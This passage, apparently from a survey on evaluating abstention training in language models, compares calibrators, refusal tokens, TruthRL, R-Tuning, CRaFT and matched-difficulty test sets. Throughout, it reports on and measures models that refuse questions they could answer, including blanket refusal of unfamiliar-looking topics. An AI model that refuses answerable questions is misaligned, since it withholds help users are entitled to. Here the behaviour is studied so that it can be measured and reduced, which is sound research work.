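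The simplest confidence score was the probability the model gave its own answer. The alternative was a calibrator, a separate program that predicts whether the answer is right. It used seven features: the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The researchers trained it on SQuAD questions and questions from one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it with a different unfamiliar dataset. Averaged over all 20 pairings, the results were:

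| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the calibrator on one unfamiliar dataset thus helped it with another, though the gain over SQuAD alone was only 2.4 points at the lower target. It helped most when the datasets were similar, such as two that both used snippets from web pages. To compare pairings, Kamath and colleagues rescaled the results, reporting how much of the gap between the model's own probability and a perfect ranking the calibrator closed.

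The model's own probability did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD and 45 percent of the time elsewhere, so a single cutoff let through too many unfamiliar questions. When all the questions in a test came from one dataset, whether SQuAD or another, the model's own probability worked almost as well as the calibrator because it ranked questions within a domain adequately.

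A program that only recognizes the domain can also score well on a mixed test. BERT got 81 percent of the SQuAD questions right and on average 39 percent of the others. A program that answered every SQuAD question and almost nothing else would have reached a coverage of about 51 percent at 80 percent accuracy, higher than the coverage from the model's own probability, without distinguishing hard SQuAD questions from easy ones. The calibrator probably relied partly on the domain, since its coverage dropped to 51.7 percent without passage length, which differs greatly between datasets. But it clearly used more than the domain, because only recognizing SQuAD questions would have given no coverage at 90 percent accuracy.

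Training on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions left the area under the risk-coverage curve practically unchanged, which fits the earlier evidence that spotting such questions is a separate skill.

### Curves for models that only say "I don't know"

All these measures require a confidence score and a forced answer for every question. A model that only answers or refuses gives a single point per run, as on the ROC plot, and an evaluator can compare that point with another model's curve. An evaluator can get more points in several ways, each of which relies on different assumptions.

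One way to rank the questions is to ask each one many times and count how often the model refuses, as Pan and colleagues did with 100 attempts. This assumes that the randomness in a model's output reflects its doubt. Ten attempts give only eleven possible refusal rates, so if the model refuses thousands of questions every time, their order in the ranking is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues, working with ordinary fine-tuning, ranked questions by how much the model's answers agreed. This measures consistency, which doesn't show how inclined the model is to refuse, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

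Developers can also train a model to produce a graded score. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on responses that began with one marker for refusals and another for ordinary replies. At test time, the model assigns a probability to the refusal marker and refuses if that probability exceeds a cutoff the operator sets. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low cutoff, the model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it, and with a high one, it says that Orwell wrote it in 1952. Varying the cutoff traces a curve of correct against false refusals without retraining.

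Jain and colleagues caution that the marker's probability may not be well calibrated. This doesn't affect the curve, which depends only on the order of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rescaled one model's overconfident scores, its risk-coverage curve stayed exactly the same. But the method assumes that the marker's probability rises with the chance of error and that the model's text matches the marker. Jain and colleagues note that this match is not guaranteed, and they had another model judge whether each response was really a refusal.

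Their main test contains 1,000 requests that a model should decline, such as unsafe, incomplete or unsupported ones, and 379 similar-looking requests that it should answer, so it doesn't show whether the marker tracks gaps in knowledge. To apply the method to abstention transfer, an evaluator would have to sort questions by the answers the model gives when it isn't allowed to abstain.

A model trained without a marker still assigns probabilities to its refusal phrases, but these are harder to use. R-Tuning's replacement version has 16 stock phrases, and several begin with words such as "The" or "It" that could also begin an answer. The evaluator therefore has to add up the probabilities of whole phrases instead of using only the probability of the first word.

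The remaining option is to vary the prompt and join the points, although prompts sometimes change discrimination as well as the threshold. Evaluators can partly check for this, because if only the threshold moves, a model that answers a question under a cautious prompt should also answer it under a bold one. Prompts also rarely produce the full range of coverage. If the model still answers 40 percent of the questions under the most cautious prompt, the evaluator has to guess the curve below 40 percent coverage, where confident errors have the most effect on AURC.

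## Separating better refusals from changed answers

Abstention training changes the answers a model gives as well as how often it refuses. If its answers improve, its selective accuracy rises even if it refuses the same questions as before, and if they get worse, its selective accuracy can fall even though its refusals have improved. An evaluator therefore needs to know which questions the model can answer after training, and these may differ from the ones it could answer before.

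The changes can be large even when the training has nothing to do with abstention. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. The researchers examined 300 trivia questions that the model had got right before the training and wrong after it. In 77 percent of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply, and a prompt with four worked examples restored correct answers to 90 percent of the 300. Accuracy on forced answers can therefore understate what a tuned model knows if the prompt or the grader is too strict.

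The amount and choice of training data also affect accuracy. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14 percent worse on factual questions than models fine-tuned on 240. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) links such losses to training on facts the model doesn't know, which makes it forget facts it already knew.

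Fine-tuning can also turn wrong answers into right ones. In an experiment in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered reliably. Of the 5,175 questions on which it had given the right option a probability below 50 percent, that probability rose on 69 percent. A model's refusals may not reflect such changes. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary training on facts does not make a model's judgment of what it knows match its new knowledge.

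The number of refusals counted as false can depend heavily on whether training also reduced the model's ability to answer. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with the paper's version of R-Tuning on CRAG, a set of factual questions, refused 91.3 percent of the school-level math problems in GSM8K. The starting model had solved 83 percent, so by its answers, at least 74 of every 100 problems were false refusals. But ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3 percent. If the R-Tuning model lost as much ability, only about 14 in 100 were false refusals. The fine-tuned model's loss probably came from learning to give short answers without working, because a model trained on its own reasoning still solved 79.5 percent.

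### Matched coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate better refusals from changed answers by comparing the trained model with its starting model at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), so that neither gains an advantage by answering fewer questions. The starting model answers every question, and the evaluator ranks its answers by a confidence score. If the trained model answers half of the questions, the evaluator keeps the most confident half of the starting model's answers and compares the error rates.

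At equal coverage, the trained model can have fewer errors for two reasons: it gives better answers, or it refuses more of the questions that the starting model got wrong. The researchers call these answering ability and distinguishing ability:

- answering ability = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ questions answered
- distinguishing ability = refused questions that the starting model got wrong ÷ all refused questions

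Together with the starting model's error rate, they give the selective risk exactly:

selective risk = starting error rate ÷ coverage − answering ability − (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage × distinguishing ability

Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and both methods answer 50 (the numbers are invented):

| | Trained model | Starting model with a confidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, starting answer wrong | 30 | 35 |
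| Refused, starting answer right | 20 | 15 |
| Answered, starting answer wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers corrected by training | 7 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled by training | 1 | 0 |
| Final wrong answers | 10 − 7 + 1 = 4 | 5 |
| Selective accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Answering ability | 6/50 = 12% | 0% |
| Distinguishing ability | 30/50 = 60% | 35/50 = 70% |

The formula gives the trained model a selective risk of 0.40 ÷ 0.50 − 0.12 − 1 × 0.60 = 0.08, or 8 percent. This model has the higher selective accuracy, although its refusals were less well chosen.

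Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, the reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers, penalizes errors and gives nothing for abstaining. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and PopQA (questions about entities in Wikidata, many of them obscure). These are the averages over the nine combinations:

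| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |
| Cutoff on the answer's average log-probability | 59.5% | 0% |
| Cutoff on the model's own rating of its answer | 74.8% | about 0% |
| Cutoff on semantic entropy | 84.6% | about 0% |

Semantic entropy comes from sampling ten more answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. It is low when most answers fall into one group, which counts as high confidence. With this score, the untrained model chose its refusals as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk (26.9 percent compared with 31.3 percent), mainly because its answers were better. A researcher who looked only at selective accuracy could easily have credited the whole gain to better abstention.

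### What distinguishing ability depends on

If a model refuses at random, the share of its refusals that fall on wrong answers equals its starting error rate on the whole test set. Random refusal therefore has a higher distinguishing ability on harder sets. The starting error rate averages 55 percent across the nine combinations, so the cutoff on log-probability was only slightly better than chance.

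A model that refuses well also scores higher on hard sets. If it refuses 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones, its distinguishing ability is 24/31 = 77 percent when 70 percent of the questions are known, and 56/59 = 95 percent when 30 percent are known.

TruthRL's results vary in the same way. For Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, its distinguishing ability was 92 percent, but random refusal would have given 80 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it was 71 percent, and random refusal would have given 19 percent. Converting the refusals to d′ gives 1.8 and 1.5, so discrimination was fairly similar. Distinguishing ability can fairly compare methods that start from the same model and answer the same share of the same questions. It cannot show by itself whether a model discriminates as well on a different test set.

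The starting model's answers are also the wrong standard if training has changed what the model knows. By that standard, refusing a question the model has learned to answer counts as a good refusal, and refusing one it has forgotten counts as a bad one. To measure a tuned model's false refusals, an evaluator has to force that model to answer the questions it refused, as in the second pass used for the Refusal Index.

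The R-Tuning results for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel illustrate the decomposition out of domain. On the held-out questions that the trained model answered, it was 6.4 points more accurate than the base model, so answering ability was 6.4 percent. Distinguishing ability fell from 89 percent on the training domains to 77 percent on the held-out ones. With random refusal, it would have risen from 62 to 66 percent, so the drop agrees with the fall in d′.

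### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, developers could train for accuracy alone and use a separate program to handle refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). In the first stage, reinforcement learning gives the model +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. In the second, the program uses a confidence score to select which answers to withhold. Their best version used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

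They compared TAPS with three kinds of abstention training at matched coverage. One was *UCPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The figures are average selective risks:

| Compared with | Abstention training | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
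| TruthRL, average of three reward settings | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |

The probe alone beat R-Tuning and UCPO without changing the model's answers. TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where it was 5 points ahead. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points behind on average. The evidence supports using TAPS as a strong baseline more than it supports a general claim that it is better than TruthRL.

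These tests were all in-domain, because the researchers trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Their result shows that a model can achieve good selective accuracy without being trained to abstain, but it doesn't show whether either kind of system would still refuse the right questions on new subjects. A probe might transfer poorly too, since it also learns from labeled examples.

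In one test, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* keeps Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and trains a separate selector on TriviaQA to predict which are correct. Compared with a simpler filter based on the original model's rating of its own answers, the selector raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered selective risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent on new TriviaQA questions. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the improvement must have come from better selection.

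On 500 out-of-domain questions from Natural Questions, the selector again scored higher than the filter on a metric that penalizes errors. But it scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, so it released too many wrong answers for the stated penalty. This could happen even if it ranked the answers well, because the researchers set its confidence scale on TriviaQA and did not adjust that scale for the new dataset.

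### TruthRL on unfamiliar datasets

After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues tested their TruthRL models out of domain on Natural Questions, on HotpotQA and on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. They conclude that TruthRL learns to recognize the limits of its knowledge rather than patterns in one dataset. Part of their evidence is that it refused 84.5 percent of a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. A model that refused every question would do even better on that set, although TruthRL refused only 24 percent of CRAG questions overall.

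The published figures allow a stronger test. The researchers also trained a variant that received −1 for both errors and abstentions, and it answered every question. Because its training was otherwise the same, its accuracy is a rough substitute for the accuracy TruthRL would have had if forced to answer. The estimates below use this substitute for Llama-3.1-8B without access to retrieved documents.

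| Dataset | Variant's accuracy (%) | TruthRL's refusals (%) | TruthRL's selective accuracy (%) | Known refused (%) | Unknown refused (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training dataset) | 42.8 | 45.0 | 70.4 | 10 | 72 | 1.9 |
| Natural Questions | 47.4 | 25.3 | 58.6 | 8 | 41 | 1.2 |
| HotpotQA | 40.2 | 47.9 | 63.7 | 17 | 68 | 1.4 |
| MuSiQue | 16.4 | 75.8 | 33.9 | 50 | 81 | 0.9 |

By this estimate, TruthRL's discrimination was weaker on all three unfamiliar datasets but still well above chance. The variant may be able to answer more questions correctly than TruthRL because its training rewarded only accuracy. If so, the table overstates false refusals and understates discrimination. TruthRL refused least often on Natural Questions and most often on MuSiQue, where its discrimination was weakest, so the refusal rate would have been a poor measure of transfer.

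### CRaFT and the effect of lost knowledge

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* introduced CRaFT, a method for reducing the false refusals that arise when developers sort training questions only by whether the base model got them right. CRaFT first fine-tunes the model briefly on questions it already answers reliably. It then drops any unknown question on which the model has started to improve, since it may soon learn the answer. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain ones.

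The researchers compared CRaFT with ordinary fine-tuning and with correctness-based refusal tuning, which follows R-Tuning's sorting rule. They trained models on TriviaQA and tested them out of domain on Natural Questions. They also trained models on MMLU and tested them out of domain on ARC-c, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Selective accuracy and refusal rates for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers:

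| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (out of domain) | MMLU | ARC-c (out of domain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, accuracy with no refusals | 66.8% | 40.3% | 66.8% | 80.6% |
| Base model told it may refuse: refusals | 25.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% | 20.3% |
| Selective accuracy | 72.2% | 44.6% | 74.6% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning: refusals | 6.9% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | 59.1% | 30.2% | 69.5% | 80.3% |
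| Correctness-based refusal tuning: refusals | 41.4% | 57.2% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Selective accuracy | 77.5% | 40.2% | 74.7% | 83.1% |

On TriviaQA, refusal tuning raised accuracy on answered questions by almost 11 points over the base model. On Natural Questions, the tuned model refused more often, but its accuracy on answered questions was the same as the base model's accuracy on all questions, as one would expect from blanket refusal.

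However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data left the model with a selective accuracy of only 30.2 percent on Natural Questions. When told it could refuse, the base model answered almost the same share of questions and got 44.6 percent of those answers right. So the fine-tuned model had probably become worse at answering. The grader may exaggerate the loss, because it accepted any reply that contained a reference answer, which favors the longer replies of an untuned chat model.

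If refusal tuning also reduced the model's forced accuracy to 30.2 percent, the model refused 43 percent of the questions it could still answer and 63 percent of those it couldn't, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. If forced accuracy stayed at 40.3 percent, the model refused 57 percent of both, and d′ is zero. The true loss may lie in between, because training on unknown facts seems to cause forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning included questions the model couldn't answer, whereas refusal tuning replaced those answers with "I don't know". Forced answers from the refusal-tuned model would show whether it refused indiscriminately or with some real discrimination, but the published results don't include them.

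Whatever the cause, the training did not help someone asking these questions, because the base model with a prompt that allowed refusals answered more of them and was more accurate on those it answered. The older LLaMA2-7B-Chat did better, with a selective accuracy of 37.0 percent on Natural Questions after refusal tuning, compared with a base accuracy of 29.3 percent.

The tuned model refused 14.5 percent of questions on MMLU but only 4.4 percent on ARC-c, an easier out-of-domain set, as expected if it knows more of the answers there. If we use the base model's accuracy in place of forced accuracy, the tuned model refused 4 percent of known and 35 percent of unknown questions on MMLU (d′ = 1.3), and 1 and 17 percent on ARC-c (d′ = 1.2). If we use the ordinarily fine-tuned model's accuracy instead, d′ is 0.9 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-c. The ARC-c values are imprecise because the model refused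 only about 50 of the 1,172 questions, but they give no clear sign that discrimination got worse.

CRaFT was more cautious on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, it cut wrong answers from 21.6 percent under correctness-based tuning to 9.6 percent, but right answers also fell, from 63.9 to 53.3 percent. On Natural Questions, its selective accuracy was 40.9 percent, about the same as the base model's accuracy.

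### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

The same researchers proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) to combine right answers, wrong answers and refusals in one number. They plot each model's share of right answers on the horizontal axis and its share of wrong answers on the vertical axis. A tuned model scores above zero if it lies below the line from the origin through the base model's point, which means its ratio of right to wrong answers is higher than the base model's.

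The score is the area of the triangle formed by the origin, the base model and the tuned model, divided by the area for a model that gets everything right. It is negative for points above the line. Written out, this becomes:

THS = accuracy − error rate × (base accuracy ÷ base error rate)

THS is accuracy minus a penalty for errors that depends on the base model, with accuracy and error rate both measured as shares of all the questions. The invented model with 60 known and 40 unknown questions gives 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so its THS is 45 − 5 × 60/40 = 37.5.

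Randomly withholding half of the base model's answers halves both its right and its wrong answers. The point moves along the line toward the origin, and the score stays at zero. This is a real advantage over accuracy minus error rate, which random refusal can raise on a hard set. If training leaves the model's answers unchanged, THS also has a simple meaning:

THS = base accuracy × (correct refusal rate − false refusal rate)

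Under this formula, the score still depends on difficulty and the refusal threshold. A model that refuses 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones scores 49 when 70 percent of the questions are known and 21 when 30 percent are. If a lower threshold raises those refusal rates to 43 and 97 percent, the score on the easier set falls from 49 to 38, even though the model distinguishes known from unknown questions just as well.

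Changed answers also affect THS. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 8.0 on MMLU without refusing any questions, because the model got more answers right. On Natural Questions, correctness-based refusal tuning scored −0.1, almost the same as random refusal. Replacing the base accuracy in the formula with the tuned model's forced accuracy would remove the effect of lost knowledge. If the forced accuracy was 30.2 percent, the Natural Questions score would be about 6.

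## Held-out sets matched for difficulty

All the measures so far sort questions by a single forced answer, so a question that a model always gets right counts the same as one it gets right half the time. This can make a model's refusals look worse on new subjects even if it treats each question as it did before. The correct and false refusal rates depend on how reliably the model knows the answers, though not on how many it knows.

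Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of the questions it gets right 90 percent of the time, 50 percent of those it gets right half the time, and 90 percent of those it gets right 10 percent of the time. One test set is an even mix of the easiest and hardest questions, and another contains only the middle group, so base accuracy is 50 percent on both. On the mixed set, the model refuses 82 percent of unknown questions and 18 percent of known ones, which gives a d′ of 1.8. On the other set, it refuses half of each, and d′ is zero.

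Psychologists met the same problem when they measured how well people judge their own decisions. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people said which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, then rated their confidence. Overall accuracy was no higher when the analysis included every contrast level instead of only the most common one, but people's confidence seemed to separate right from wrong answers better on all five measures, with the area under the ROC curve rising by 0.034. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that this inflation would cancel out in a comparison if both groups had the same mix of easy and hard trials, but there is no guarantee that they do. Two subject domains are unlikely to have the same mix by chance, so an evaluator has to match the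 whole spread of success rates as well as the average.

### Matching and reweighting

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question several times, say ten, with a prompt that forbids abstaining and a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. The share of right answers estimates the question's success rate.
2. Sort the questions from both domains into bands by success rate.
3. Give both domains the same distribution across the bands. Either draw equal numbers of questions from each band at random, or keep every question and weight it.
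4. Collect fresh forced answers to check the match and to label each question as known or unknown.
5. Let the model abstain, and compare both refusal rates between the domains, band by band.

To reweight the held-out domain, the evaluator divides the training domain's share of questions in a band by the held-out domain's share. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions in each domain:

| Success rate | Training questions | Held-out questions | Refused, training | Refused, held-out | Weight of each held-out question |
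|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 500 | 80% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 200 | 300 | 40% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 600 | 200 | 10% | 30% | 3 |

Within a narrow band, whether a model gets a single forced answer right is largely luck. Even a model with good judgment will therefore refuse known and unknown questions in the same band at similar rates, and the example assumes these rates are equal. Such a model refuses less often in higher bands. Transfer means that the refusal rate in each band stays about the same in the new domain.

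Over all the bands, the example gives these results:

| | Training domain | Held-out domain, unweighted | Held-out domain, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 66% | 38% | 66% |
| All questions refused | 30% | 58% | 42% |
| Known questions refused | 17% | 41% | 33% |
| Unknown questions refused | 56% | 69% | 59% |

The unweighted false refusal rate is 24 points higher in the held-out domain. Reweighting reduces the gap to about 16 points, all of which come from questions the model usually gets right. If the model's refusal rate in each band had stayed the same as in the training domain, its unweighted false refusal rate would still have risen from 17 to 31 percent.

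The same effect may partly explain why LLaMA-7B's false refusals tripled on ParaRel. The published figures are based on one answer per question from the base model, so they don't show how many of the known held-out questions it knew reliably.

### The base or the tuned model as the yardstick

The success rates used for matching can come from the model before or after abstention training. To judge whether a tuned model's refusals suit what it now knows, the evaluator needs that model's own success rates when it is forced to answer. The base model is more practical for comparing several training methods because it gives one matched set for all of them. The evaluator can then check the match for each tuned model by forcing it to answer the same questions. If its accuracy differs between the two domains, the sets aren't equally difficult for that model.

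Zhang, Wang and colleagues also test every method on the same questions, using only those for which all the methods produced a valid output. This makes the comparison fair, but if invalid outputs are more common on hard questions, dropping those questions makes the test easier.

A tuned model may keep refusing even when the prompt forbids it. If the evaluator counts those refusals as wrong answers, the model will appear not to know the answers, and its refusals will look justified. The evaluator should at least report how often the model refuses despite the prompt in each domain.

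A model can also give a different answer when forced to choose than when free to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o first had to choose one of four options, then saw the same question with a fifth option for abstaining. Its original choice was still its top choice among the four in 82 percent of cases. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* checks for such changes and reports that comparisons between models' refusals and their confidence depended on how the analysis treated those changes.

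### Selection error

Ten forced answers per question give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy on that question. A model that answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time still has about an 11 percent chance of getting it wrong all ten times (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). A band of questions that the model got wrong all ten times will therefore include some that it can sometimes answer. With 20 answers per question, that chance falls to about 1 percent.

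These errors don't cancel out between domains. Suppose 90 percent of the questions in an easy domain have a true success rate of 80 percent and the rest have one of 20 percent, while a hard domain has the opposite mix. An evaluator selects the questions from each domain that the model answered correctly in exactly five of ten attempts. Both kinds of question have the same chance of this result, about 2.6 percent, so the selected questions keep the mix of their domain. The two sets look matched because the model scored 50 percent on both, but the average true success rate is 74 percent in the easy domain's set and 26 percent in the hard domain's.

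Fresh forced answers reveal the gap in difficulty because they were not used to select the questions. The evaluator can then take more samples per question, or move each estimate toward its domain's average, before matching again. Checking the new match requires another set of fresh answers, since using the second batch to select questions brings back the same error.

### Sample size and intervals

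Splitting a test into bands leaves few questions in each. If a model refuses 30 percent of 100 questions in a band, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 percent. An evaluator needs about 290 questions from each domain in the band to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20 and 30 percent. Weighting also reduces precision. In the example above, 200 held-out questions are weighted to count as 600, and the 1,000 weighted questions give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones.

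A bootstrap can provide intervals for the final comparison. It draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to a question together, and repeats the weighting and the calculation for each resample. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses 2,000 resamples, stratified by dataset and, for one of the datasets, by the popularity of the question's subject. Where several questions share a passage or an image, the bootstrap should draw passages or images rather than individual questions, because errors on the same material tend to occur together.

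The same paper calculates one of its comparisons only where both groups contain at least 20 questions. That minimum is low, since a refusal rate of 50 percent among 20 questions has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. An evaluator can merge a small difficulty band with its neighbour or give no estimate for it, but should set the rule before looking at the refusals.

### Why each domain needs its own score

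Combining two domains in one score can make a model look aware of its ignorance when it only recognizes the topic. Take 1,000 questions from a domain with a base accuracy of 80 percent and 1,000 from one with 30 percent. A model answers every question in the first domain and refuses every question in the second:

| | Known | Unknown | Known refused | Unknown refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
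| First domain | 800 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Second domain | 300 | 700 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Both together | 1,100 | 900 | 27% | 78% | 0.75 |

The pooled d′ is about 1.4, higher than LLaMA-7B's on the held-out domains of ParaRel. Yet within each domain, the model refuses questions it knows at the same rate as questions it doesn't.

AUROC compares every known question with every unknown one, and 63 percent of the 990,000 pairs take one question from each domain. The model gets 560,000 of these right and only 60,000 wrong, just by ranking the first domain above the second. Counting only pairs from the same domain brings the score back to 0.5.

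This happens with real data as well. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy in most ParaRel domains was close to either 0 or 100 percent. They then tried to predict which questions it would get right without using any information from the model itself. Their predictor used a text-embedding model of 22.7 million parameters, which turns a question into numbers that reflect its subject and form but knows few facts. They compared it with a probe that read Llama's internal activations and with two versions of Llama's confidence in its answer. Each predictor faced an ordinary split of ParaRel and one in which the training and test domains did not overlap:

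| Predictor | AUROC, same domains | AUROC, new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama's confidence | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama's confidence when told to answer in one word | 0.69 | 0.73 |

On familiar domains, the text-only predictor did nearly as well as the probe. This supports the suspicion that R-Tuning's models, trained on the same dataset, had partly learned which kinds of questions they tended to get wrong. One version of the confidence score still worked on new domains, so the model had some usable information about its own knowledge there.

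Seo and colleagues estimate self-awareness by subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score, which gives 0.06 on the same domains and 0.13 on new ones. The increase is hard to interpret because the two sources of information overlap and a predictor already at 0.83 leaves little room for improvement. The text-only score is more useful as a baseline, published for each test set to show how much of a model's apparent discrimination could come from the questions alone.

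Some benchmarks already publish results by domain. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse when the material they receive doesn't support an answer. It ranks domains separately by how hard it is to answer their questions and how hard it is to refuse correctly. DeepSeek-R1's refusal accuracy ranged from 40.0 to 51.6 percent across domains.

### Unfamiliar-looking questions that the model knows

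The most useful questions for detecting blanket refusal are those that look unfamiliar but that the model can answer. A model that recognizes its own limits will answer them. One that has learned to avoid unfamiliar topics will not:

| Question | Model that recognizes its limits | Model that recognizes only the topic | Model that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, known | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
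| Familiar, unknown | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Unfamiliar-looking, known | **Answers** | **Refuses** | **Refuses** |
| Unfamiliar-looking, unknown | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Most questions in a hard out-of-domain test fall in the bottom row, where all three models behave the same. Familiar unknown questions distinguish the first model from the second, but a model can learn from patterns in its training domains to refuse those questions.

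To find suitable questions, an evaluator can start with held-out questions that the model got right in all ten forced answers, and confirm them with fresh forced answers. The evaluator can then use a text-only predictor, trained on the abstention training questions, to select those that look like questions the model would fail, and compare refusals on them with refusals on training-domain questions that the model answers equally reliably. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options should change between samples, because a model that always picks the second option could otherwise get some questions right all ten times by position alone.

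A model that never refuses would also score perfectly on these questions, so the result has to appear beside the refusal rate on unknown questions from the same domain.

### Holding the question fixed

Some experiments avoid the matching problem by changing only one thing about each question. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers. Each question has two versions, both with an option to abstain. One includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong answer. A model that refuses questions because they are about the Arctic would refuse both versions equally often.

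Eight models answered each version three times. With the correct answer present, they abstained on between 0 and 63 percent of questions. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 points on average:

| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer absent | Rise in points | d′ (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 0.28 |
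| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 0.06 |

Only the increases for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for testing eight models. The d′ values suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash discriminated about as well as those two, and that its increase was smaller because it had a lower overall tendency to abstain.

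Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is present, even if the model couldn't have identified it. By the forced-answer definition, many of these abstentions may be correct. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained, got roughly 58 percent of these questions right. ChatGPT Astra answered far fewer, but about 92 percent of its answers were right, according to a recalculation from the published scores. It probably abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But when the correct option was missing, it chose a wrong one 26 percent of the time. This is further evidence that a model can abstain on questions it would get wrong and still be poor at recognizing a faulty question. The quality of the questions is also uncertain, because automated checks approved them and no expert in the field reviewed a sample.

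*AQUA-BENCH* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) controls for missing knowledge better in a similar test with sound recordings. It scores a model on the faulty version of a question only if the model got the original right. Audio Flamingo 3 identified 77.5 percent of animal sounds, but when the correct animal was missing from the options, it chose "None of the above" for only 0.7 percent of the sounds it had identified. Ignorance of the sounds therefore can't be the main cause of this failure. However, each model is scored on a different set of questions. LTU got only 5 percent of the originals right, probably some of them by guessing, and scored 61.1 percent on the faulty versions of those few.

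Other experiments keep the question the same and change the prompt. Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to logic questions and sorted the questions by the number of steps in the proof. Models chose "Unknown" more often as proofs got longer, but the rate could exceed 20 percent even for proofs of one to three steps, so difficulty explains only part of the effect. The researchers then repeated the questions on which models had abstained. Models abstained in all three repeats on 66 percent of these questions, so averaging over repeated runs would not have removed the bias.

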